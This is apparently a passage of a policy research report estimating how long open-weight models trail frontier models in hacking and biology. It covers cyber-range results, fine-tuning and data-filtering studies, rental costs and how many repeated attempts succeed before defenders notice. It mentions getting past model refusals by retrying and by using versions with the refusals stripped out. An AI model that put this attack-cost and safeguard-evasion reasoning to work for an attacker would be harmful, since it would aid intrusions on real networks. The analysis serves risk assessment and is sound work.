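Refusals probably had little effect on the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI overcame this by retrying a few times. K3.1 Pro refused nothing. AISI tested the closed models with their misuse filters switched off, so the lags reflect what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. For someone without special access, an open model could be the more useful hacking tool even while its capabilities are months behind.

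Sudden jumps at the frontier make the lag harder to estimate. K3 averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones", and five fewer than Mythos Preview. AISI's results include no closed model between those two, which came out two months apart, so the lag could be anywhere from three to five months. The estimate also depends on when it is made, because the lag keeps growing until an open model makes the same jump.

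Using a model's announcement date instead of its download date makes a smaller difference. K3.1 Pro was about four and a half months behind Mythos 5 when Moonshot AI announced it, and almost five months behind when anyone could download it.

### Hacking compared with general ability

Since January 2026, open-weight models had been four months behind on Epoch AI's general index as of that May. Epoch AI's later estimate for hacking was six to seven months, so hacking seems to spread more slowly. But the two estimates are half a year apart and rest on different models. It is better to compare both lags for the same model:

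| Open-weight model | General lag | Hacking lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months (CAISI) | 5 months on short tasks, more than 7 on ranges (AISI) |
| GLM-5.2 | 6 months (CAISI) | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on ranges (AISI) |
| Kimi K3 | 1 to 6 months (Raschka, scaling01) | 3 to 5 months on "The Last Ones" |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months (Raschka) | 4.5 to 5 months on ranges (UK AISI) |

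The first two models had a shorter lag in hacking on short tasks than in general ability. CAISI found the same pattern in one assessment of GLM-5.2, whose overall ability matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025 while its hacking ability matched Opus 4.6 from February 2026. K3.1 Pro is the clearest case of a longer hacking lag, but Moonshot AI had deliberately weakened that model. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the general lags, which vary more between indexes than the hacking lags do.

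Open models therefore learn to do short hacking tasks about as quickly as they gain other abilities, but seem to take two or three months longer to learn long attacks. The estimate for long attacks rests mainly on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety practices, also tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

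Clark suspects that open models do worse on long attacks because they sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. That may have been true of GLM-5.2, but it doesn't fit K3.1 Pro well, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges.

Frontier models also improve at similar speeds in hacking and programming. METR, a research non-profit, estimates that the length of the software tasks that models can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. UK AISI's estimate for hacking before Mythos Preview was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when UK AISI left out any single model. The same lag in months therefore means a similar gap in ability in both fields.

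### How much longer small models take

Four of the open models in these comparisons have between about 700 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, and K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion class. Even at four bits per weight, GLM-5.3 needs about 350 gigabytes of memory, roughly 11 times as much as an RTX 5090 gaming card has. So when K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, that level of hacking ability became available only to people who could buy or rent data-centre hardware.

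There seems to be no published result for a small model on any of AISI's ranges, so the further delay for small models is known only for short tasks, and only roughly. In late 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek R1, a very large open model released that January, scored 16.7% on Cybench, the set of professional hacking exercises. Less than a year after R1's release, a small model had caught up with it on these exercises: the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that CTF-Dojo trained on successful hacking attempts scored 17.5%. But the two tests used different agent software, and R1 was weak at hacking for its size.

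OpenAI's gpt-oss did much better in the same CAISI evaluation. It has at most 117 billion parameters, but it scored 49.5% on Cybench. An updated DeepSeek R1 with 685 billion parameters scored 35.5%. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known flaws in web applications, gpt-oss scored 42.2% and R1 scored 36.0%.

Among the larger open models of 2026, hacking ability doesn't follow size either. GLM-5.2 has less than half the parameters of DeepSeek V4 Pro but beat it on both short tasks and ranges. GLM-5.3 then improved on GLM-5.2 without a larger base, and eWeek reports that Z.ai credits the whole gain to further training. These results would be very unlikely if hacking depended on size as much as factual recall does. Small models may therefore be able to learn much more hacking than they know today.

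That is less certain for long attacks, where small models' trouble using several tools in sequence would hurt them most. The nearest public comparison is *Pentest Tests* (raesene, 2026), in which large models and two small ones, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-35b-a3b, attack Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run a company's software). Each scenario has one specific weakness, and the model has 15 minutes to steal a secret key. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy took about 20 times that limit.

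If small models are six to twelve months behind the frontier in hacking, as they were on general tests in 2025, one of them should match Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges between December 2026 and June 2027. Small models have difficulty with long sequences of steps, so the later date is more likely, and it could take even longer.

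## How training choices lengthen or shorten the lag

Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's improvement in hacking to further training, since the model is no larger than GLM-5.2. Developers can also limit a model's dangerous capabilities by leaving hazardous material out of its training data. The lag therefore depends partly on developers' choices, but no single developer controls it, because it ends as soon as anyone publishes an open model that matches the earlier frontier models.

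### How far OpenAI could push gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which means little once anyone can change the weights. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could improve a finished model but not build one as good from scratch.

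Researchers removed a model's refusals with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests | Slight gain on professional exercises, within the margin of error |
| Compared with OpenAI's o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's own tests, worse on the others, about level on SecureBio's | No better on any test |
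| Compared with other open models | Best overall | Not compared |

In biology, the extra training took gpt-oss-120b to roughly the level of a model OpenAI had released about four months earlier. That left it behind the frontier, since in July OpenAI had begun treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as having "High" capability in biology. The trained model also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of the training targeted that skill.

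For one new test, biologists with PhDs wrote questions about 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves and that do not appear online. gpt-oss-120b did significantly better on this test than other open models, both with and without the extra training.

The model improved more at biology than at hacking after the extra training, but this is weak evidence that it learned much more biology. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to the missing refusals and the browser. Removing refusals only exposes what a model already knows, and a browser lets it look up what it doesn't.

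Neither change helped with hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and the trained version didn't try to use the browser in 74% of its attempts. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools and dropping promising ideas too soon, and had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, so a few hundred hacking exercises did little to fix these problems.

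None of the models, including o3, completed any of five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones, too many for retrying to be a practical substitute for skill. Someone looking for flaws in a private copy of a program could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably set off an alarm.

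The study could understate the risk. The hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software, so better training data might have helped more. Wallace and colleagues also gave the other open models no extra training, so those models look less capable than an attacker could make them.

### What has changed since 2025

The result for hacking is now out of date. Even in 2025, CTF-Dojo greatly improved Qwen3-32B's hacking by training it on a few hundred successful attempts. That model may have had more room to improve because its developer had given it less training as an agent.

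In 2026 the gains were much larger. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically for security work, and that the model later broke into Firefox. The clearest case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more training. On Moonshot AI's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. About three months later, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without filtering out hacking data solved 90.5%.

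Both models started from the same base model, so size can't explain the difference. More likely, open models had overcome the general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back. An agent that can use its tools and persist with a good idea can gain more from security practice.

No study published in 2026 seems to compare a model's biology ability before and after extra training. Further training probably now shortens the lag more in hacking than in biology, because practical laboratory skill is much harder to check automatically than hacking skill. Some of the benefit may also reach small models. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might reach OpenAI's "High" level if progress continued at a similar pace.

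### Did Kimi K3 learn from a frontier model?

Distillation can also shorten the lag, because a developer that copies a stronger model's answers doesn't have to discover good solutions by trial and error. Microsoft AI (2026) accepts that copying is faster but prefers to have its models learn abilities directly, because it considers copied abilities harder to steer.

The student model can learn only from the answers that the teacher model gives. If a frontier developer's filters block requests for advanced hacking, the model's answers will contain plenty of ordinary programming but few complete attacks. Copying could therefore shorten the lag much more in programming than in hacking.

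The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this happened with Kimi K3. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. K3 roughly matched Claude Fable 5 on command-line work but scored less than half as much as the best US models on the Chrome exploits that UK AISI and CAISI used.

The two institutes switched off the US models' filters for this test, so they measured abilities that Moonshot AI could hardly have copied through a public service.

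This is only a hypothesis, and it depends on an unproven allegation. K3 may instead be weaker at very hard problems of every kind. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, K3 was also far behind the frontier in mathematics, which developers have no reason to filter. Moonshot AI's own results show a similar gap on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, where K3 scored 23.4, compared with 28.6 for Fable 5 and 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

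K3's biology scores don't fit the hypothesis well either. Frontier developers also restrict answers about dangerous biology, so if blocked answers left large gaps in a student model's abilities, K3 should have done badly on SecureBio's pathogen test, but it came close to GPT-5.5. One possible reply is that K3 could learn about pathogens from scientific papers, while detailed public examples of browser attacks are much rarer.

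Moonshot AI may also have put little effort into K3's hacking skills. K3.1 Pro became much better at building exploits within about three months, and Moonshot AI traced the improvement to its own training data and practice tasks. Some of that material could still have come from other companies' models. Part of K3's apparent weakness may come from the tests, since UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models. But a 44-point gap is too large for that to be the main reason.

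A frontier developer could test whether misuse filters limit what distillation passes on. It could train two copies of a small model on a larger model's answers, one on answers given with the larger model's filters on and the other on answers given with them off. If both copies were equally good at programming but only the second could build exploits, that would be strong evidence that they do. Misuse filters would then slow the spread of hacking ability as well as block individual attackers. K3.1 Pro's rapid improvement suggests that the delay would last months at most.

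### Leaving out dangerous biology

Filtering the training data is a more direct way to lengthen the lag. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. The models were otherwise alike, so the differences between them show the effect of the filtering.

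The researchers first searched every document for terms linked to hazardous biology, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents passed this check. A small classifier, a model that assigns text to categories, could then sort the rest into hazardous and harmless. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

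#### What the models lost

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with questions from WMDP-Bio. When they scored each possible answer separately, so that a model could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models also did worse than the unfiltered one on multiple-choice questions, but showed no clear loss on tests of common sense, reading and subjects outside biology.

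Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers first removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Shanghai AI Lab's WMDP-Bio scores may therefore overstate how much small models know about hazardous biology.

#### How long the effect lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the filtered models up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biology text. The models substantially resisted learning the missing material, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the main alternative safeguard in the study.

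This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the text the models originally learned from. The researchers say that this isn't very much, and that an attacker who could do this much training could probably do more. They expect good data to be harder to get. Creating the full set of WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect and check, so someone who could do that would probably not be a novice.

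#### When the answer is in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Other safeguards made this harder, but none withstood every attack the researchers tried.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. That is enough to learn a simple fact, but a model can still help a beginner understand a paper. Filtering should reduce help with troubleshooting more than help with questions with published answers, because a beginner whose experiment failed may not know what to look up.

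#### Will it work for larger models?

The experiment used small models that were weaker than others of their size and had not been trained as chat assistants. It also relied on multiple-choice questions, which measure practical skill poorly. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related ones, and only an experiment at that size could show how often.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss shows that reducing the amount of biology text in training is not enough to limit a model's biology ability. OpenAI filtered out harmful material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained on the full datasets. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology.

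A model can learn a fact from far fewer examples than the internet contains. At the rate Smith and colleagues measured, halving the number of publications on a topic would lower recall by only about 2.4 points. Removing nearly every document on a topic has a much larger effect, because it leaves the model almost nothing to learn from.

Filtering training data has worked less well for biological sequence models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, because researchers have sometimes recovered the knowledge that was filtered out.

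### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried something similar for hacking in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company saw its model get steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during training. Moonshot AI traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice problems. Maier says that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, which is slightly overstated given the security tasks.

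For the open release, Moonshot AI removed security-related data from both stages of training and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many servers' operating systems. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to get its own code to run on the target with the usual protections in place. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for four models.

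| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, but the released version still scored 47.7 points higher than K3. K3.1 Pro came out about 100 days after K3, and its unfiltered version scored 57.2 points higher. At that pace, 9.5 points is about 17 days of progress. Z.ai added almost as much lag by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks.

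Even that small effect is uncertain. Moonshot AI has not published the test, and Maier's main criticism is that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models. The four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved, though the test could also have 42 tasks or another multiple of 21. If it has only 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the data removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

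UK AISI found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, but this doesn't show what effect filtering had, because Moonshot AI did not release the unfiltered version for comparison. The finding is consistent with another of the company's claims, that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

Moonshot AI presents that delay as a deliberate policy. It doesn't want open models to advance the frontier of hacking, and it argues that hacking ability should spread gradually so that defenders can use it too, for example to check old code that is rarely reviewed for security. Under a policy like this, a developer can aim for a particular lag. But if it stays a fixed distance behind the frontier, it will still release more dangerous models as the frontier advances.

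One developer's restraint also does little if others don't share it. On Moonshot AI's own test, the released K3.1 Pro scored lower than DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, so an attacker could have used V4.1-Flash instead. Data filtering lengthens the lag to open models only if every developer able to reach the same level of capability uses it, or if the developers that don't are much further behind.

### Why facts are easier to filter than skills

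Filtering worked for biology, but other researchers had less success filtering out toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because specialist facts are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents has little chance of guessing them. Rudeness needs no special knowledge, so a model can produce it after learning from almost any collection of human writing.

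Hacking seems to be somewhere in between. Some of it depends on particular facts, such as how one browser arranges its memory, but much of it is reading code, testing ideas and working out why a program crashed, all of which ordinary programming teaches. Moonshot AI kept its general programming tasks, which probably explains why K3.1 Pro remained so good at building exploits. Removing them as well would have ruined it as a programming assistant.

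A model can also rebuild a skill, such as writing exploits, by practicing it. But practice at a computer won't reveal the temperature at which a particular virus grows best unless the model can find the answer somewhere or test it in a laboratory.

The two experiments removed data at different times, so they don't prove that biology is easier to filter. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data, whereas Moonshot AI started from K3, which could already build some exploits. A fairer test would be to train two models from scratch, one without security material, and then give both the same programming practice. If the filtered model caught up quickly, that would confirm that hacking is mostly a general skill.

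Biology requires reasoning as well as facts. Step-by-step reasoning helps models find faults in protocols, and a model could learn this reasoning from harmless experiments. Filtering the training data would probably leave a model able to find an obvious mistake in a protocol but unable to recall the unusual detail that makes a dangerous procedure work.

Filtering training data could add a lot to the lag in biology for small models, which have little room for obscure facts. But filtering can't change the models that people have already downloaded. Large open models with strong virology scores are already public, so filtering can only delay the abilities that those models don't yet have and keep the abilities they do have out of future small models.

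## Hardware, running costs and repeated attempts

Even after a model's weights are public, anyone who wants to misuse it needs a computer that can run it. This is a serious obstacle for someone trying to run the largest open models at home, but a small one for anyone willing to rent a server.

### Fitting the weights into memory

The memory that a model's weights take up is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

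The table applies this at four bits per parameter and compares the result with the 32 gigabytes on an RTX 5090.

| Model | Total parameters | Memory at four bits | RTX 5090s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 16 gigabytes | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 59 gigabytes | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 700 billion | 350 gigabytes | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 gigabytes | 25 |
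| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes | 44 |

Kimi K3's actual download is larger, at about 1.56 terabytes according to the chip maker AMD (2026), because Moonshot AI compressed the experts to about four bits per weight but stored other parts at higher precision. AMD ran K3 on a single server with eight data-centre cards. The weights filled about two-thirds of the server's memory, and a text of a million tokens would add only about 5%.

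*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* mentions developers who report running K3 on clusters of consumer graphics cards. Ordinary computer memory is much cheaper than graphics memory, and a used server with enough of it to hold K3 can cost less than $10,000.

But such a server is slow. K3's 104 billion active parameters take up 52 gigabytes at four bits each, and the server has to read them all for every token it generates. If its memory delivers 400 gigabytes a second, it can generate at most about eight tokens a second, or a million tokens in a day and a half. Each of the eight cards in AMD's server reads its memory 20 times as fast.

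### What it costs to rent or buy

On November 12, 2026, the graphics card rental company Spheron charged $53.92 an hour (about $1,300 a day) for eight Nvidia B300 cards, which together have enough memory to hold K3. This was a "spot" price, which usually means the company can take the machines back at short notice. Eight of the slightly older B200 cards have about 25 gigabytes too little memory, and 32 of the still older H100s cost $70.40 an hour.

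Buying the hardware for K3 costs much more than renting it. Featherless, a company that hosts open models, estimates the price at $740,000, enough for about 19 months of nonstop rental at Spheron's price. Featherless has an interest in making ownership look expensive, but even half that sum is more than most individuals can afford. The company charges $7,592 a month for a private server with four cards running the smaller GLM-5.2.

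Most users don't need a whole server, because they can pay a hosting company by the token. In July 2026 AISI compared the cost of two open-weight models with that of the closed models they roughly matched on short hacking tasks. The costs per solved task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Model | Run of 100 million tokens | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
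| First | Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| | GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Second | Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 70 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per run and 45 times cheaper per solved task. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed. The figures are also of little use for judging hard tasks, since V4 Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5 on "The Last Ones".

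An attacker who wanted privacy would not get these prices. For $1.19, they could rent Spheron's eight-card server for about 80 seconds, far too short for a long attack. A shared service can charge so little because it divides each server among many customers and gives large discounts on text that the model has already processed. In *The Rise of Affordable Models*, the security company XBOW reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was poor value in its tests, mainly because the preview service rarely reused processed text.

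Faisal reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on UK AISI's newer ranges cost about $42 each through a paid service. Each attempt could use up to 200 million tokens. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot AI charges $2 per million tokens of new input and $10 per million of output, so 200 million tokens at full price would cost at least $400. The successful runs must therefore have ended early or consisted mostly of repeated input billed at a discount.

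The $42 figure also excludes failed attempts. K3.1 Pro completed Doing Life in three of ten attempts and Doing Life Advanced in one of ten. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced. Failed attempts may well cost more, because a model that never finishes can use up its whole budget. Even so, both figures are below the roughly $1,000 that GLM-5.3 needed for each attack on Firefox.

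### When cheap attempts can replace skill

At these prices, an attacker can afford to fail often. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance of at least one success. The last column assumes that every attempt costs $42.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for a 90% chance | Cost |
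|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | $290 |
| 10% | 22 | $920 |
| 1% | 230 | $9,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | $97,000 |

The number of attempts needed is very uncertain when the success rate comes from a small test. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.25% to 45%, so an attacker might need anywhere from four to about 900 attempts.

Repeated attempts can make a cheap model competitive with a much better one. Someone could run DeepSeek V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run of Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of success on one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro would need a success rate of only about 1% per run to have the same chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the runs are independent. GLM-5.2 has a smaller price advantage over Opus 4.6, so it would need a success rate of about 31% per run to match the same 50% chance.

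XBOW runs models in its own attack software against real web applications with known flaws, mostly without giving them the source code. Anthropic's Mythos was stronger than GLM in these tests, but XBOW argues that a cheaper model such as GLM can be the better choice for someone with more time than money.

Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says in CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that cheaper models given more time "come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". He says this didn't work six months earlier because open models couldn't stay on track during long tasks. That agrees with AISI's finding that older models soon stopped benefiting from larger token budgets. XBOW's agent software probably helps too, and a novice attacker might not have anything as good.

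### When more attempts don't help

The formula fails when attempts aren't independent. Suppose a model's 10% average comes from one network in ten that it always breaks into and nine that it never does. Trying again would then be useless against a chosen company, but an attacker who didn't care whom they hit could move on to the next one. Real models are less consistent. Liu and colleagues found large differences between runs in their tests, so another attempt at the same target can turn out differently.

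Repetition also can't help if the chance of success is zero. K3.1 Pro's 12 failures on the Zero Energy range are compatible with a 5% success rate per attempt, which would give a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts. But the model's chance may instead be zero because it lacks a skill that the attack requires.

The biggest problem for an attacker is that a real target may notice. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. If the attacker keeps trying, then:

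chance of succeeding before being caught = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

A model that succeeds once in ten attempts has a 36% chance of succeeding before defenders catch it if they notice a fifth of its failures, and an 18% chance if they notice half. Without defenders, its chance of succeeding at least once would approach 100% as it made more attempts.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Models have improved since then, but the ranges that K3.1 Pro completed had no penalty for setting off alerts, so its results don't show how many attempts it would get against a real company. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to such tests.

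Cheap repeated attempts should help more with building exploits than with breaking into a monitored network, because an attacker can work on a private copy of a program where nobody is watching.

### Repetition in biology

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated attempts, found that more attempts produce correct answers to more problems, but that this helps only if the correct answers can be identified. An attacker who takes over a machine knows that the attack worked, but someone who asks a model 22 times why an experiment failed may get several different answers with no sign of which is right.

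Taking the most common answer doesn't solve this, because if a model is usually wrong about a hard question, its most common answer may well be wrong.

A beginner could check each answer against a textbook or ask another model to judge it, but these checks miss some wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this problem with programming tasks. Models kept trying until their code passed a limited set of tests, and the researchers then tested the passing code more thoroughly.

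Weaker models more often wrote faulty code that passed the limited tests. Some did this so often that they could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten and sometimes zero.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that right answers always pass the check and wrong answers pass 10% of the time. A model that is right 5% of the time then ends up with a correct answer only 34% of the time, however often it tries, compared with 91% for a model that is right half the time. The study covers only code, so applying it to biology is an analogy, but checks on laboratory advice are probably less reliable than tests on a short program.

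A physical experiment is a better check, but it is slow. If each trial takes a week, 22 trials in a row take five months, and each one uses up materials. A well-equipped laboratory can run many trials at once, so repetition favours people who already have staff and money. Repetition also works better for biology done through software, where running the code catches many mistakes.

### Who is still limited by size

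Model size mostly limits people who want to work alone and offline. They can run a small model on a gaming graphics card, or a very large one slowly from ordinary computer memory. The slow option limits how many attempts they can make. If the model generates 1% of the tokens in a 100-million-token attempt, 22 attempts at eight tokens a second would take about a month, plus the time needed to process the input.

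A criminal group with a few thousand dollars, or an individual with a credit card, can rent a server for $54 an hour and run several attempts at once. Renters give up secrecy, because another company supplies the hardware and takes the payment. Only a group that can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on its own machines can run several attempts at once without involving such a company.

Hosting companies could therefore help control the use of large open-weight models. A developer's safeguards don't come with a downloaded model, but a company that runs the model for paying customers can add its own. It can read requests, refuse them and close accounts. A company that only rents out servers usually can't see what a customer asks a model, but it knows who is paying and how much hardware they use.

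Developers have some influence over hosts through their licences. Under Kimi K3's licence, companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot AI, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Moonshot AI could use those agreements to require misuse monitoring. But smaller hosts don't need an agreement, and companies can run K3 internally without restriction.

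Hosts don't yet seem to offer much protection. None of the hosts Epoch AI used for its Firefox attacks stopped the work. Filtering would be hard to do well, because security staff testing their own systems send many of the same requests as attackers. If one host turns an attacker away, they can try another, perhaps in a different country, or use a stolen account.

Stricter hosts could still make large-scale misuse slower and riskier, especially for people who depend on cheap shared services, but they would not affect a 32-billion-parameter model running on someone's own graphics card.

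## How long safeguards on frontier models stay useful

Misuse filters, account checks and restricted access can keep a dangerous ability from the public only while every model with that ability has these safeguards. How long that lasts depends on when the ability first appears in a frontier model, in an open-weight model of any size, and in a small model.

| Which models have the ability | Who can use it | What frontier-only safeguards do |
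|---|---|---|
| Only closed-weight frontier models | Customers of a few companies | Apply to every user |
| Also a large open-weight model | Anyone who can pay for data-centre hardware or a hosting company | Stop only people who can't or won't use the open model |
| Also a small model | Anyone with a gaming graphics card | No longer prevent access |

Safeguards on frontier models lose most of their protective value when a large open-weight model is released. Few people own the hardware to run Kimi K3, but anyone can rent it for about $54 an hour, and hosting companies have rarely blocked misuse. Users also don't need any skill to get around a model's trained refusals, because people already share versions on Hugging Face with the refusals removed, according to *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policymakers.

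### The dates for hacking

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, was the first model to complete AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones". Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to do it, and Moonshot AI published its weights on July 27. Only closed models had this ability during the 111 days between those dates.

That figure is somewhat short, because Kimi K3 finished only one attempt in ten, while Mythos Preview finished three in ten. An open model at least as good as Mythos Preview on AISI's ranges may not have arrived until November 4, when Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Counting to that date gives 211 days. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, so defenders could in principle have had up to six more weeks.

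The other dated example is the gap of almost five months between Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, and the same K3.1 Pro weights in November. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking tests. Counting from Mythos Preview would again give about seven months.

UK AISI concluded in December that the gap between frontier and open models had "broadly held" since July, while the hacking ability of open models had risen. A steady gap means that safeguards on each new ability stay useful for about the same length of time, but the abilities that become available without safeguards are increasingly dangerous.

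The next period has already begun, because two OpenAI models have beaten AISI's Zero Energy range (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). If open models lag by four to seven months, counting from mid-November 2026, one would reach that level between March and June 2027.

There are no dates for small models. If they trail the frontier by six to twelve months in hacking, as they did on general tests in 2025, a small model should complete "The Last Ones" between October 2026 and April 2027. Nobody seems to have published an attempt, so one may already have completed it.

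### The dates for biology

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its stricter biological safeguards for the first time, as a precaution. The company could not rule out that the model would help novices, but it had not shown that it would, so the date does not mark a proven ability.

Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's questions about pathogens, so it has no useful score to compare with those of open-weight models. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier. On text-only virology questions, gpt-oss-120b came close to o3's score in August 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it in April 2026. Large open models therefore reached roughly o3's level between three and eleven months after Anthropic's warning.

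Even this range depends on what counts as dangerous. OpenAI judged that gpt-oss-120b fell short of its "High" level in biology, so by that standard dangerous biology ability had not yet reached open models in August 2025. No public body seems to have said when an open model first reached such a threshold.

No recent small model has a published virology score, so the date for home computers is unknown. It is also unclear what any of these dates mean in practice. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices who had access to Claude Opus 4, one of the models tested, completed the core tasks no more often than those with only the internet. A model that completes a cyber range has carried out a simulated attack, but a high virology score has no such direct link to a finished pathogen.

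### Why abilities spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) made the general argument before any of these models existed. It starts from the fact that training a model to a given standard gets cheaper over time. Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

They write the relationship between money and performance as:

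performance = f(investment in computing)

The function *f* rises over time because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need less computing. Chip performance per dollar doubles about every two years, and the computing needed to label photographs halved about every nine months. Together these rates halve the cost every six and a half months, a 160-fold fall over four years. The actual cost fell a little over 200-fold between 2017 and 2021, which roughly matches this estimate.

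As *f* rises, a fixed level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect too, so they tend to discover new abilities first and to have better models by the time others catch up.

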